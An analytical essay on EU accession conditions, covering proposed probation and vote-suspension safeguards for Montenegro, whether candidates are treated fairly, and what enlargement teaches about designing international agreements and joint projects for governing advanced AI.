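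The paper contains two separate ideas about voting. The first is to suspend a new member's votes after a serious breach. Liboreiro reports that the five would let four fifths of the governments do this, instead of requiring the unanimity that defeated Article 7. The second is to limit a new member's veto for some years, regardless of its conduct, in areas such as foreign policy, enlargement and the long-term budget. The five asked only for an "in-depth discussion" of this second idea.

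One proposed safeguard would protect "sincere cooperation", the treaty duty to help the EU carry out its tasks. Critics accused Orbán of breaching that duty when he went back on the Ukraine loan.

The paper also suggests longer transitional periods, possibly including limits on workers beyond seven years. *Challenge accepted* (2026), from the Dutch institute Clingendael, supports strong rule-of-law safeguards but doubts the case for longer limits on workers. It points out that workers from the candidate countries already come, often through unregulated routes with harmful effects, and that longer limits would not stop them.

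### Montenegro's ten-year probation

The New Union Post's *The non-paper outlining how new safeguard clauses would work* (2026) describes an informal document from October in which the Commission turned the discussion into draft legal texts. The governments then argued over how long the safeguard clauses should last. On 10 November the plan was 15 years, according to Euronews' *La UE busca vetar votos a nuevos socios y acorrala a Montenegro* (2026). Six days later, Euronews' *L'UE envisage de réduire à 10 ans la période probatoire* (2026) reported that the governments were considering ten.

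Euronews' *EU moves towards 10-year probation period for new members* (2026) reported that the governments' ambassadors broadly backed a ten-year probation for new members, during which their voting rights could be suspended for breaches like Orbán's. If Montenegro joins in 2028, its probation would run until 2038.

On 7 December, EU governments were close to a deal that would let member states suspend a newcomer's votes for serious breaches of the EU's rules and values, according to Euronews' *EU nears deal on 'anti-Orbán' safeguards for future members* (2026). Montenegro's treaty would set the precedent. Under the old clauses, the Commission decided whether to act.

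| Tool | Applies to | Who decides on the penalty | How long the EU can use it | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 7 | All members | National leaders unanimously find a breach, then ministers vote by qualified majority | No limit | Loss of votes |
| Safeguard clauses of 2004, 2007 and 2013 | New members | The Commission | Three years | Loss of some single market or judicial cooperation benefits |
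| Five-country paper, June 2026 | New members | Four fifths of governments, for loss of votes | More than three years | Loss of votes or funds |
| Plan for Montenegro, December 2026 | Montenegro first, then later entrants | Member states, majority not final | Ten years | Loss of votes |

Montenegro would not vote on its own case, so a four-fifths majority would require 22 of the other 27 governments. To block a suspension, Montenegro would need the support of six other governments, whereas under Article 7 an accused government needs only one. Both this threshold and the rule on who may start a case could change until the governments conclude the deal.

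*Safeguards and post-accession conditionality for Montenegro*, a paper from the Brussels think tank EPC, proposes a different decision rule, under which Commission measures would take effect unless a qualified majority of governments voted against them. The Council can now protect a backsliding member by doing nothing, but under this rule it would have to vote to block the measures. EPC also wants a range of penalties, so that the EU has options between ignoring a breach and taking away a country's vote. It thinks safeguards should cover how a government appoints judges and informally influences prosecutors, because it sees these as greater risks than changes to the law.

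Monitoring after accession is also unsettled. The Commission wants to keep checking Montenegro after it joins, but some governments question what that would add, according to Euronews' *Commission wants to keep monitoring Montenegro after it joins the EU* (2026). Their doubts are understandable given the record in Bulgaria and Romania. But governments that are supposed to judge a breach will need evidence, and monitoring reports might have more effect than they did in those two countries if a member could lose its votes.

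Even after a deal on the clauses, the rest of the treaty would still have to be written. Pisonero Hernández reports in *EU Council's ad hoc working group responsible for drafting Montenegro's accession treaty* that European sources thought in the spring that the drafting was unlikely to finish this year.

### Would it have stopped Orbán?

The old three-year clauses could not have been used against Orbán, since Hungary's expired in 2007, before he returned to power. A ten-year clause would have run until May 2014, by which time Hungary had a new constitution, a new media regulator and many new judges. But it would have expired before Poland's main conflict over the courts began in late 2015, eleven and a half years after entry. The 15-year version would have covered both countries.

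A lower voting threshold helps only when most governments want to act, and before 2014 they did not. Most were still treating Hungary as a legal problem for the Commission, and Orbán's party belonged to the largest group in the European Parliament, alongside Germany's Christian Democrats. It is doubtful that 21 governments would have voted to suspend Hungary's voting rights then.

It is unclear whether losing its vote would make a government restore its courts. Montenegro would have about 0.14% of the EU's population, so its vote would rarely change the result of a qualified-majority decision. Suspending its voting rights would mainly take away its veto, and with it the chance to bargain as Orbán did over Ukraine. That would protect the other members well, but the EU would probably also have to withhold money to change what the government does at home.

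### Is a probation fair, and is it legal?

Critics of the plan fear it would create two classes of member. The strength of this objection depends on which voting limit the treaty includes. If Montenegro lost its veto automatically, its citizens would have less say than Malta's for years without having done anything wrong. Suspension after a breach is easier to defend. Enlargement commissioner Marta Kos says countries that comply would not notice the safeguards, according to N1's *EU begins work on draft accession treaty for Montenegro*.

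That is too reassuring if the definition of a breach is vague. Using a veto is legal, but if blocking a decision that 27 others want could count as a failure of sincere cooperation, a small new member might vote with the majority out of caution, even when it had a real interest at stake. The clause would be safer if it defined breaches precisely and let the Court of Justice review each suspension.

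Article 49 lets an accession treaty adjust the EU treaties, and all members ratify it, so clauses in it would have the same legal rank as the EU treaties. Subotić argues that EU law tolerates temporary differences in how members are treated, such as the limits on workers from new member states after 2004 and the ban on new rescue aid to Croatian shipyards for at least ten years. In 2007 the Court of Justice rejected Poland's complaint that its farmers initially received lower payments, because farming in the new member states was in a different situation from farming in the old ones.

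Restricting new members' votes is harder to justify on that reasoning. Polish farms differed from French ones, but a Montenegrin government that captures its courts does as much damage as an Italian one would. Article 49 also permits only the adjustments that an accession entails, and opponents could argue that a special version of Article 7 for new members goes further. The courts have not settled this. A temporary suspension tied to a proven breach has a better chance of surviving a legal challenge than a blanket limit on the veto.

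The exemption for existing members is the most awkward part. Liboreiro names Hungary, Poland and Slovakia as the countries where the EU has struggled most with backsliding, and all three would keep the protection of unanimity, while the EU would apply its strictest test to a country of about 620,000 people. In July, Austria and other Member States' *One Union, one finish line* (2026) proposed a separate framework for accession treaties. Its title suggests that some governments dislike a lasting distinction between old and new members.

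The argument for applying a stricter test only to new members is that existing members would have to agree unanimously to change Article 7 for themselves, and the governments most likely to be targeted would refuse. Subotić sees a longer safeguard clause as a way to cover the years until the EU has stronger rules for everyone. This would be more convincing if the clause lapsed as soon as those rules were in place. As it stands, existing members have no deadline for accepting the stricter test themselves.

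The practical argument for the probation is that it could make accession treaties easier to ratify. Most people in Germany, France, Austria, Czechia and Belgium oppose further enlargement, according to the EU survey that Subotić cites, and three of those countries signed the June paper. Clingendael counters that limits on votes make membership less attractive, and Montenegro's president has warned that they could lead to further problems, as Euronews' *EU voting limits could open Pandora's box, Montenegro president says* (2026) reported. But Montenegro is still better off with a conditional vote than with a treaty that grants an unconditional vote but is rejected by the French parliament.

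## Are the EU's conditions imposed on candidates?

Montenegro will have to accept a ten-year probation that it had no formal part in designing. Candidates submit their own negotiating positions in ordinary chapters, but they cannot negotiate these safeguards, according to Euronews' *EU candidates will not have a say on anti-Orbán safeguards* (2026). Critics have long argued more broadly that the EU dictates its conditions to countries too weak to refuse. This charge combines several complaints, some much better founded than others.

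Bosnia and Herzegovina has had decisions literally imposed on it. Since 1997 an international official, the High Representative, has had the power to enact laws there and dismiss elected politicians. In June 2004 Paddy Ashdown, then both High Representative and the EU's special representative, removed about 60 Bosnian Serb officials in one day. Accession conditions are milder, because a government that refuses one stays in office and keeps its laws but gives up progress towards membership.

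### Rules that candidates did not write

Candidates have had to adopt existing EU law since the first enlargement. Kochenov and Basheska trace the principle to 1969, when the six founders decided that applicants must accept the treaties and the decisions taken under them. The text of Article 49 does not require this.

On 30 June 1970, the day accession talks opened with Britain, Denmark, Ireland and Norway, the six existing members agreed that members' boats should have equal access to each other's waters. This benefited the six, because the four applicants had much richer fishing grounds. Norwegians voted against joining in 1972, partly because of fishing.

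Candidates can usually negotiate only the timing of EU rules, but they occasionally win permanent exceptions. Sweden won an exemption from the EU's ban on selling snus, a moist oral tobacco, and Malta won a permanent right to restrict purchases of second homes. These exceptions are rare and small, so the complaint that the EU imposes its conditions is basically accurate.

The usual reply is that a common market needs common rules. A Polish dairy can sell in Spain without further checks because both countries apply the same hygiene law, and every exception would bring some of those checks back. This argument is convincing for food and machinery, but less so for fishing rights, which divide up a limited resource.

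The EU has also been willing to depart from equal rules to protect its own members. *Negotiating Turkey's Membership to the European Union* notes that the 2005 framework for Turkey's talks mentioned "permanent safeguard clauses" on the movement of people, regional funding and agriculture. The Commission now wants to limit Ukraine's farm exports after the country joins. If the single market can work with those exceptions, it could presumably work with a few that candidates asked for.

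Defenders of the process also say newcomers soon help to write the next rules. Spain joined in 1986 and within six years had secured a new fund for the poorer members. Poland joined in 2004 and worked with Sweden to design the Eastern Partnership, which the EU launched with six former Soviet republics in 2009. Old rules are harder to change, because the members that benefit from them can resist. Britain never got rid of equal access to fishing waters in 47 years of membership. The defenders' argument also depends on newcomers having a full vote, which is one reason limits on voting have caused much more anger than limits on farm payments.

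### Standards that members do not have to meet

Minority protection is the usual example of a double standard between candidates and members. The Commission assessed candidates against the Council of Europe's Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities, the main European treaty on the subject. France has never signed it, and Belgium, Greece and Luxembourg have signed but not ratified it. Latvia ratified it in 2005, a year after joining the EU.

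Kochenov and Basheska note that the EU demanded minority protection from candidates while having no coherent policy on minorities at home. The EU can also judge candidates on matters on which it cannot legislate for its members. France can therefore hold up a candidate over minority rights, though it officially recognises no minorities of its own.

Since 2009 the EU treaties have listed minority rights among the values that bind every member, which has narrowed the formal gap between members' obligations and candidates'. But the Commission reviews candidates' minority policies each autumn and does not do the same for members such as France, which also have no negotiating chapters to close.

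Montenegro's ambassador, Petar Marković, makes a similar point about the rule of law. He says in Bertuzzi's *Safeguards for new EU members need objective criteria, Montenegro's ambassador says* (2026) that his country already does better than some members in the Commission's review. Transparency International's 2024 corruption index supports his claim, with Montenegro on 46 points, ahead of Bulgaria on 43 and Hungary on 41.

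The EU has good reason to examine candidates more closely than members and ask them for more proof, because it can refuse a candidate but cannot expel a member. This does not justify requiring something that several members reject for themselves, so the complaint is largely right about minority rights.

Still, a demand can be good even when members are not held to it. The stateless children who could become Estonian citizens after 1998 were better off, regardless of France's position on minorities. It would be better to hold members to the standard too than to excuse candidates from it.

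### Do deadlines weaken parliaments?

Heather Grabbe argued in *How does Europeanization affect CEE governance?* (2001) that accession favoured governments over parliaments and efficiency over legitimacy. Ministers negotiate, officials who know EU law draft the bill, and deputies receive it with a deadline. Amending it may put it in conflict with EU law and delay a chapter of the accession negotiations.

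Serbia's parliament has at times passed more than half of its laws by urgent procedure, which leaves little time for debate. The Commission has repeatedly criticised this, although its own requests for faster alignment give ministers an excuse. Some of the urgent laws had little to do with the EU, so the government probably also used the procedure for its own convenience.

On the most contested reforms, deputies have kept much more power. Estonia's parliament twice rejected the citizenship changes the Commission wanted, members of Slovakia's governing parties helped defeat a law on "subversive" rallies, and North Macedonia's parliament has still not passed its constitutional amendments. Some EU conditions also restrain the executive directly, by protecting judges and anti-corruption prosecutors from ministers.

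The complaint therefore holds mainly for technical law, of which there is a great deal. Member states' parliaments also have to pass much of this law without changing its substance, but their ministers had a vote on it in the Council.

### Conditions that arrive late

The 1993 criteria did not require candidates to settle disputes with their neighbours. Kochenov and Basheska describe how that condition developed through practice. EU leaders stressed the need for good neighbourly relations in 1994, and Croatia later became the first candidate to face a real test of the condition, over its border with Slovenia. Kochenov and Basheska find that the EU has applied the condition inconsistently. North Macedonia has faced a series of such demands.

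Some late changes to the conditions are sensible, such as the stricter rule-of-law tests the EU adopted after admitting Bulgaria and Romania too early. A country that applies afterwards can decide whether membership is still worthwhile under those tests, but one that has nearly finished the accession process cannot reconsider in the same way, because it has already made most of its reforms.

In the earlier example, a government four years from entry has a 90% chance of admission. Membership is worth about 59 to it and the reforms cost 30, so under the compliance inequality it would accept an extra demand costing up to about 29. Three years later, it is one year from entry and only 5 of the 30 remains. Membership is now worth 81, so the government would accept an extra demand costing up to 76.

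Existing members can therefore ask for far more at the end of the process than at the beginning. This weakens the argument that candidates apply freely and may withdraw. Norway and Iceland could withdraw because they already had access to most of the single market. Montenegro would give up 14 years of work by withdrawing, and Ukraine would be withdrawing during a war.

Members do have a reason to avoid adding requirements, since other candidates are watching. In July, Italy, Austria, Croatia, Czechia, Greece, Slovakia and Slovenia circulated a paper arguing that new requirements "would discourage candidates and weaken the Union's influence in its neighbourhood", as European Western Balkans (2026) reported. If later candidates expect new requirements at the end, they are likely to see reform as more burdensome from the start.

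### The dispute over the 2026 safeguards

Montenegro objects to only part of the plan, despite the talk of "second-class membership". Marković told Bertuzzi that his country supported safeguards, partly because they could make the treaty easier to ratify. He wanted the EU to set objective criteria for a breach before Montenegro joined and to judge each case separately. He opposed any limit on voting rights that applied before a country had done anything wrong. He also thought it unfair to change the method so late for the first country to accept the current one.

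The Commission's October plan left new members' veto rights unchanged. Montenegro's prime minister, Milojko Spajić, welcomed it the same day and said his government had lobbied hard for that outcome, according to Federalna's *Spajić pozdravio prijedlog Evropske komisije* (2026). Montenegro had no formal say in the plan, but it had allies who did. The effect of its lobbying is hard to judge because the seven governments behind the July paper wanted something similar anyway.

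The New Union Post reported that the member states had begun discussing the safeguards by late October. In early November Montenegro's minister for European affairs, Maida Gorčević, said that second-class membership would be unjust and would not be full membership (Oslobođenje's *Crnogorska ministrica* (2026)). *EU Candidate Countries Excluded from Talks on Safeguards Against Hungarian Vetoes* (Oren 2026) describes Montenegrin officials as wary of attacking the proposal in public and trying to influence its wording through friendly governments. One would expect this of a country that has almost finished the accession process and has little to gain from a quarrel.

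On 2 December President Jakov Milatović said that joining without voting rights was out of the question. *Milatović protiv ulaske Crne Gore u EU bez prava glasa* (2026) reports his warning that voting limits could open a "Pandora's box" for existing members too, presumably because once the EU had accepted a limit for newcomers, it would be easier to propose one for others. He also supported safeguards.

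In early December, governments were close to a deal that would suspend votes only after a serious breach, which is nearly what Montenegro said it could accept. The remaining problem is the definition of a breach, and this is where Montenegro's exclusion from the drafting does the most harm. It will formally consent to the definition by signing and ratifying the treaty, but only at the point when it has the most to lose by refusing.

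Other candidates disagree about how much a vote is worth:

- Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, would accept fewer rights. Harici's *EU candidate nations divided over proposed two-speed membership model* quotes him calling France and Germany "the adult members of the family". He thinks a small country gains by not being responsible for the big ones' mistakes.
- Serbia's president, Aleksandar Vučić, joined Rama in suggesting that their countries could enter without a veto. Milatović called the idea "legitimate" but not Montenegro's course, according to Alfapress' *Membership without voting rights*.
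- Ukraine rejects any second-class status, Harici reports.
- In Georgia, Shalva Papuashvili, the speaker of parliament, said that the plan would divide the EU into "first-class" and "second-class" nations (JAMnews' *'Legal segregation'*). His government has itself put off accession talks, so the argument is also convenient for it.

Serbia had the most to gain from a faster route to membership because its talks had stalled. Montenegro expected full membership soon, so it had no reason to accept less. Candidates' ideas of a fair deal seem to depend partly on how long they expect to wait.

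Enlargement commissioner Marta Kos said in October that newcomers would have the same rights as everyone else. That is hard to reconcile with a probation that no existing member has to serve. Earlier newcomers also had transitional limits, but they could vote from their first day, so Eunews (2025) was right to call a ranking of members new.

### Does it matter whether candidates feel fairly treated?

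Support for membership has fallen in several countries where people have reason to feel badly treated. In Serbia it was around 70% in government polls in 2009, and mostly between 40% and 55% over the next decade. In April 2022, when the EU was pressing Serbia to impose sanctions on Russia, an Ipsos poll found 44% against joining and 35% in favour. In North Macedonia support fell from about 90% in the late 2000s to between 60% and 70% in the early 2020s. In Turkey the share who called membership a good thing almost halved between 2004 and 2010.

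Unfairness is only one possible cause. The euro crisis made the EU less attractive everywhere, most EU members had recognised Kosovo's independence, and much of Serbia's pro-government press is friendly to Russia. In Serbian government polls, many people have chosen the EU's "constant conditions and blackmail" as an explanation for slow progress, but the wording of that option invites people to choose it.

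North Macedonia is a better comparison, because two groups in the same country faced the same demand. In 2022, polls found that most ethnic Macedonians opposed the compromise with Bulgaria, which concerned their language and history, while most ethnic Albanians supported it. People evidently object less to an EU condition when somebody else has to make the concession. Most people in both groups still wanted to join the EU.

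Turkish public support for joining the EU also recovered. In a 2022 survey for the German Marshall Fund, almost 60% said they would vote to join. But the government had become far more authoritarian since 2010, so public support alone did little to produce reform.

Research suggests that perceived legitimacy has a real but limited effect on compliance. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago, and about half of them again a year later. People who saw the police and courts as legitimate were more likely to obey the law, and whether they saw them as legitimate depended heavily on whether they thought the procedures were fair. Tyler studied individuals, though, while the EU deals with governments and can offer them much larger rewards.

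In *Fake, partial and imposed compliance* (2009), Gergana Noutcheva argued that Western Balkan politicians complied poorly with EU demands that affected sovereignty, because they thought the demands served the EU's security interests and could dispute them on principle. In 2002, for instance, the EU pressed Montenegro to stay in a common state with Serbia. The two republics agreed to a loose union that barely functioned, and Montenegro left it in 2006. The EU also refused to conclude an agreement with Bosnia unless Bosnia centralised its police, although EU members organise their own police in many different ways. After years of deadlock, Bosnia passed a weak law in 2008, and the EU accepted it.

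These demands also threatened local leaders' power, so the external incentives model could explain the same failures without referring to legitimacy. Serbia handed over Ratko Mladić although most Serbs opposed it, so a government can comply even when voters feel a demand is unjust. Their sense of injustice is a greater obstacle when the constitution requires approval by referendum or by a large parliamentary majority.

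Milatović warned in Warsaw in October that a long process can wear down public support, and attributed Montenegro's strong support to visible results, such as student exchanges and the common payment area (Federalna's *Milatović* (2026)). An electoral list backed by the student protest movement won Serbia's election in October, and The New Union Post reported that its future government might put EU accession to a referendum.

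## Could membership conditions work on a large peer power?

A candidate that feels badly treated usually carries on, because it has no better option. A country about as strong as the club's leading members could simply walk away. The argument that conditions would fail on such a peer power has three steps:

1. Conditions work when the applicant needs the club far more than the club needs the applicant.
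2. A peer power does not need the club that much more.
3. A peer will therefore refuse the conditions or bargain over them.

The EU has mostly set membership conditions for candidates that depended heavily on it for trade. *The External Dimension of Joining and Leaving the EU* contrasts accession talks with negotiations "between equal sovereign nations". Dependence was not enough by itself, since Mečiar's Slovakia also needed the EU and still refused to reform. The EU has dealt with so few large applicants that it is hard to say whether conditions can work without dependence.

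### How large were the applicants?

| Country | Members it faced | Its economy as a share of theirs | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 2004 | 15 | About 2% | Took over EU law and joined |
| All ten entrants, 2004 | 15 | About 5% | Took over EU law and joined |
| Russia, 2004 | The same 15 | About 5% | Declined the neighbourhood policy |
| Britain, 1961 | 6 | About a third | Applied, and France vetoed it |
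| Britain, mid-1970s | 8 | About 20% | Joined, then reopened the terms |

The last figure follows from foreign secretary James Callaghan's estimate that Britain would soon have 16.5% of the Community's national income, quoted in *The 1974-75 UK Renegotiation of EEC Membership and Referendum* (Miller, 2015). The other figures are rough calculations at market exchange rates.

Russia's economy was only about as big as the ten entrants' economies combined, so it was not the EU's economic peer. But it had nuclear weapons and supplied much of the EU's gas, and its leaders saw it as a great power. China's economy is now nearly two thirds the size of America's, so neither Russia's case nor Britain's closely matches China's.

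### Russia asks for a partnership of equals

In 1994, when Russia was weak and its foreign minister wanted close ties with the West, it signed an agreement with the EU stating that full partnership depended on completing its political and economic reforms. Adomeit (2011), in *Russia and its Near Neighbourhood*, contrasts this with the strategy Russia gave the EU in 1999. As "a world power situated on two continents", Russia now wanted to remain free to decide its own domestic and foreign policies. In 2004 it politely declined to join the EU's neighbourhood policy.

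According to Stewart's *EU relations with Russia and the eastern neighbourhood* (2009), Russia's leaders disliked being treated like Moldova or Morocco. They insisted on a separate arrangement, the four "common spaces", which covered the economy, justice and internal security, external security, and research and education. The European Commission (2004) noted that the EU and Russia had agreed on the idea of these spaces in May 2003, so Russia seems to have sought special treatment even before the neighbourhood policy formally began.

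Russia got better terms than its neighbours. Their action plans put democracy and human rights first, while the EU-Russia common spaces had no section on democracy, as CEPS complained in 2005. Russia also kept access to the neighbourhood policy's funds, which paid for more than 700 academic exchange scholarships.

Russia's case suggests that a great power will bargain its way out of conditions. But Russia's status had less effect on how it was governed than on what it had to sign, since the EU's neighbourhood policy also did little to change small countries that accepted its conditions, such as Azerbaijan.

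The partnership of equals achieved little. The Commission's 2008 progress report listed only one main achievement on external security, help with destroying chemical weapons. Stewart blames mistrust on both sides and Russia's preference for dealing with individual member states. A large outsider can get much of what it wants from a bloc by making separate deals with its members, which is harder for a small country like Albania.

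### Britain bargains from inside

Britain stayed out of the European Coal and Steel Community, the EU's forerunner, in the early 1950s. In 1960 it helped found the European Free Trade Association as an alternative to the new European Economic Community, but it applied to join the Economic Community the following year. French president Charles de Gaulle vetoed its entry in 1963 and again in 1967, partly because he thought Britain's ties to the United States would change the Community. The three-step argument leaves out the possibility that a club may turn a peer away because it would be too influential as a member.

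Britain joined in 1973, after de Gaulle had left office. It accepted the existing rules, including a farm policy that suited it badly because it imported much of its food from the Commonwealth. It therefore paid a lot in import levies and received little farm money. Under its accession treaty, Britain's contribution was due to rise from 8.6% of the Community's revenue in 1973 to 18.9% in 1977, according to CVCE's *The British contribution*.

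Britain's new Labour government demanded better terms in 1974, and Foreign Secretary James Callaghan told the other members of the European Community that Britain might negotiate its withdrawal if it didn't get them. The other members agreed to a regional fund, a mechanism for correcting budget contributions, and continued market access for New Zealand's dairy products. In June 1975, 67% of British voters chose to stay.

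The correction mechanism turned out to be worth nothing to Britain, which in 1979–80 still provided 20% of the Community's revenue and received 12% of its spending. Margaret Thatcher, who became prime minister in 1979, first won a temporary reduction and then, in June 1984, a lasting rebate, which the other members paid for. A minister told parliament that Britain would get about £600 million that year (Hansard (1984)). After that, it would get back 66% of the gap between its value added tax payments to the Community and what it received.

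Thatcher had leverage because the Community was running short of money and could not raise its revenue ceiling without Britain's consent. Small members have the same veto. Greece secured extra regional funding in 1985 after threatening to block the entry of Spain and Portugal. Britain's size made its threat to leave more worrying, but most of its bargaining power over the rebate came from being a member.

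A large country can accept conditions it did not write if it thinks staying out would be worse. It may bargain over them once it is inside. In a joint AGI project, it might have access to the model weights by then.

### A club of allies or two equal founders

The United States and its allies could start the project and let China join later if it met their conditions. This would work only if China badly needed the project. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. With a lead that short, the allies could offer China little that it would not soon have anyway, except perhaps advanced chips. A longer lead would make membership more valuable to China, but would also make China more afraid of what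 the allies might do with their AI.

The alternative is to make the two countries equal founders. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty on this basis in November 2025, though it would restrict AI development rather than organize it. Its parties would promise not to develop superintelligence, AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out humanity's destruction.

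The two powers would be the first members of an executive council, which could take new decisions only by consensus. Either member could also veto decisions of the technical body that ran the agreement day to day. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 computing operations, somewhat less than some leading models of 2025 used. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Each country would also have to place all but its smallest groups of AI chips in declared facilities that inspectors could visit.

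Neither power would have to apply to the other or meet the other's entry test, but all other countries would face something much closer to the EU's method. The council could admit more members or invite other countries to its discussions, but those countries would have no right to a seat. Countries that stayed out would be denied AI chips, and the coalition could impose sanctions if it needed stronger pressure. Most countries would need the coalition far more than it needed them, so the first step of the argument suggests that conditions could work on them, though they might not regard the arrangement as legitimate.

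Equal vetoes could also make the limits harder to update. The technical body's director could tighten them immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both powers approved it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, after two years, a training run at the legal limit could achieve what would have taken nine times as much computation at the start. The draft restricts research to slow this progress, but if some continued, a power that wanted looser limits could get the same effect by refusing to approve tighter ones.

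Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. The draft shows how parity could work, but it doesn't show that either government would accept it.

### Rival organisations

A country that can join another organisation has less reason to accept a club's conditions, and China has already founded an alternative. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). They included Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, and the organisation is outside the United Nations system (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). Three days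 later, the foreign ministry said China was the first country to ratify, counted 38 founding members and invited more countries to join, according to Xinhua.

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, by Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), compares China's plans for the organisation with 14 other AI governance bodies and agreements. They found that WAICO would be open to any sovereign state and would not test its values, whereas several Western-led bodies require members to share democratic values. They interpret WAICO as "competitive regime creation", in which states dissatisfied with existing institutions build their own. The paper was written before WAICO was founded and relies on China's stated plans, so it does not show how the organisation will behave.

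Under the compliance inequality, a rival weakens a government's incentive to comply if it offers the same benefits as the club without conditions. In the earlier example, the prospect of membership is worth about 59 to a government today, and the reforms cost 30. If a rival supplied half of those benefits without conditions, joining the club would add just under 30, and the government would no longer comply. A rival that supplied different benefits would not have this effect unless the country had to choose between the rival and the club.

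At present WAICO looks like the second kind. The Chinese foreign ministry says WAICO will focus on practical cooperation and on building AI capacity in developing countries. That is no substitute for a share in controlling AGI. WAICO would become a more serious rival if China used it to distribute its best models or large amounts of computing power.

The EU has faced both strong and weak rivals. Armenia chose the Russian-led customs union over the EU, whereas Britain left EFTA because it wanted access to the EU's larger market.

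### Can mutual obligations bind peers?

The second step of the argument leaves out restraint by the other side, which a peer may need badly. If each government fears the other's AI programme, each can offer to limit its own in return for the same. Neither has to wait years for a reward, and either can resume its programme if it catches the other cheating.

The EU itself began with something like membership conditions for a large power. After the Second World War, the Western allies controlled how much of the coal and steel from Germany's Ruhr region was exported. In 1951 France, West Germany and four neighbours agreed to put their coal and steel under a common authority, and the allied controls ended. West Germany found common rules easier to accept than one-sided controls, but it was still partly under occupation and so was hardly France's peer.

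Scher and colleagues point to arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union, where each side could check the other's compliance. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the two destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and inspected each other's sites. The United States withdrew in 2019, after accusing Russia of breaking it. Mutual obligations can therefore bind powers that would never accept one-sided conditions, but only while both want the agreement. Scher and colleagues caution that such precedents show only that a mechanism is feasible and don't establish that it will be effective.

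AI would be harder to check than missiles because, although inspectors can count chips, researchers can pass on a better training method in a conversation. The draft provides for interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers and intelligence work by each side to try to address this.

Punishing a peer is also difficult when that peer helps decide the penalty. EU rules limit budget deficits to 3% of national output. Portugal exceeded the limit in 2001 and brought its deficit back down after the Commission started proceedings. France and Germany exceeded it repeatedly, but in November 2003 they won enough support from other finance ministers to suspend the proceedings against them. In the draft AI treaty, the council must approve short-notice "challenge" inspections. If the general consensus rule applied to these approvals, either power could block an inspection of its own sites.

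A joint AGI project between equals would be riskier than an agreement on restraint, because a partner that left could take copies of the weights or the methods with it. Scher and colleagues suggest that the two powers might lift their restrictions once certain conditions are met, possibly including a globally monitored project to develop AI. Starting with restrictions would let the two governments find out whether inspections worked before they shared anything they could not take back.

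## Which lessons would carry over to a joint AGI project?

No published proposal for a joint AGI project appears to use EU accession as its model. In *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, Bayer (2025) wants the EU to lead a new AI body, but bases the case on the EU's record as a regulator and its credibility abroad. Any lesson from enlargement is therefore an analogy, applied to plans that were designed with other precedents in mind.

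### Two designs

The philosopher William MacAskill set out the more detailed plan, "Intelsat for AGI", in Forethought's January note. Intelsat was the organisation through which the United States and its allies built a global satellite communications network in the 1960s. Nine countries would found the AGI version. Five (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Others could buy in later, and the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* invites China and the EU.

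Votes would be allocated by equity. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Later entrants could buy 23% in stages, though companies that bought shares would get no votes. The remaining 10% would be for countries "in good standing", including those that never join. To qualify, a country must not train AI with more than 10^27 computing operations without permission, and must not attack members. It would then get a share of the profits, paid access to some of the project's models and a promise that nobody will use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

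Excluding a country that is willing to pay and follow the rules would take two thirds of the votes, whereas in the EU a single government can do it. If every share carried a vote, the nine founders would have 67%, just enough to exclude a country. But at the start only the founders would hold shares, and the United States would have 78% of the votes. In MacAskill's summary, six of the nine founders must also agree, but this requirement is not in the treaty text. Selling shares to newcomers is not on the list of decisions that need two thirds either, so the United States could probably delay an applicant without excluding it, much as EU members do by vetoing intermediate steps.

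MacAskill has become less sure that a joint AGI project is desirable at all, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI safe.

The other design is an American-led partnership of democratic allies and AI companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, which has three tiers of allies that differ in how much they pay, how much technology they receive and how early they get access. A country might have to join an agreement controlling advanced chips before it could enter the AI partnership. The United States would probably make the decisions after consulting the others. Belfield would exclude China because of the espionage risk, but would share some information with it to show that the project was not a threat.

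### The two settings compared

| Factor | Result in the EU | In a joint AGI project | Does the lesson carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of conditions | Croatia could help find a fugitive but could not prove that it had no missing maps | Inspectors can count chips but not read intentions | Yes |
| Reward | Membership changed laws that persuasion had not | Possibly far larger, but nobody can inspect it in advance | Mostly |
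| Speed | Montenegro is still negotiating after 14 years | Founders may have only a few years | No |
| Credibility | North Macedonia changed its name and then met new vetoes | Founders may stop needing new members | Yes, but it is harder to achieve |
| Cost at home | Governments resisted reforms that threatened their power | Low for most countries, high for the few with advanced AI | Partly |
| Outside options | Norway and Iceland could comfortably stay out | Rival projects, or shares in AI companies | Yes |
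| Enforcement | Frozen money did not make Hungary restore its courts | Founders can switch off access but cannot retrieve a copy | Partly |

Clear conditions should be easier to write for AI than for courts, if they concern conduct. Existing AI bodies mostly use other tests. Of the 15 bodies and agreements that Guey and colleagues coded, four admit members by shared values, four are open to every state, and most of the others are regional bodies or clubs. Scher and colleagues expect that their American-Chinese council might later add states with significant power or leverage over AI development. That is realistic, but it gives countries a reason to build up their own AI programmes to earn a seat, whereas requiring a limit on training would reward restraint.

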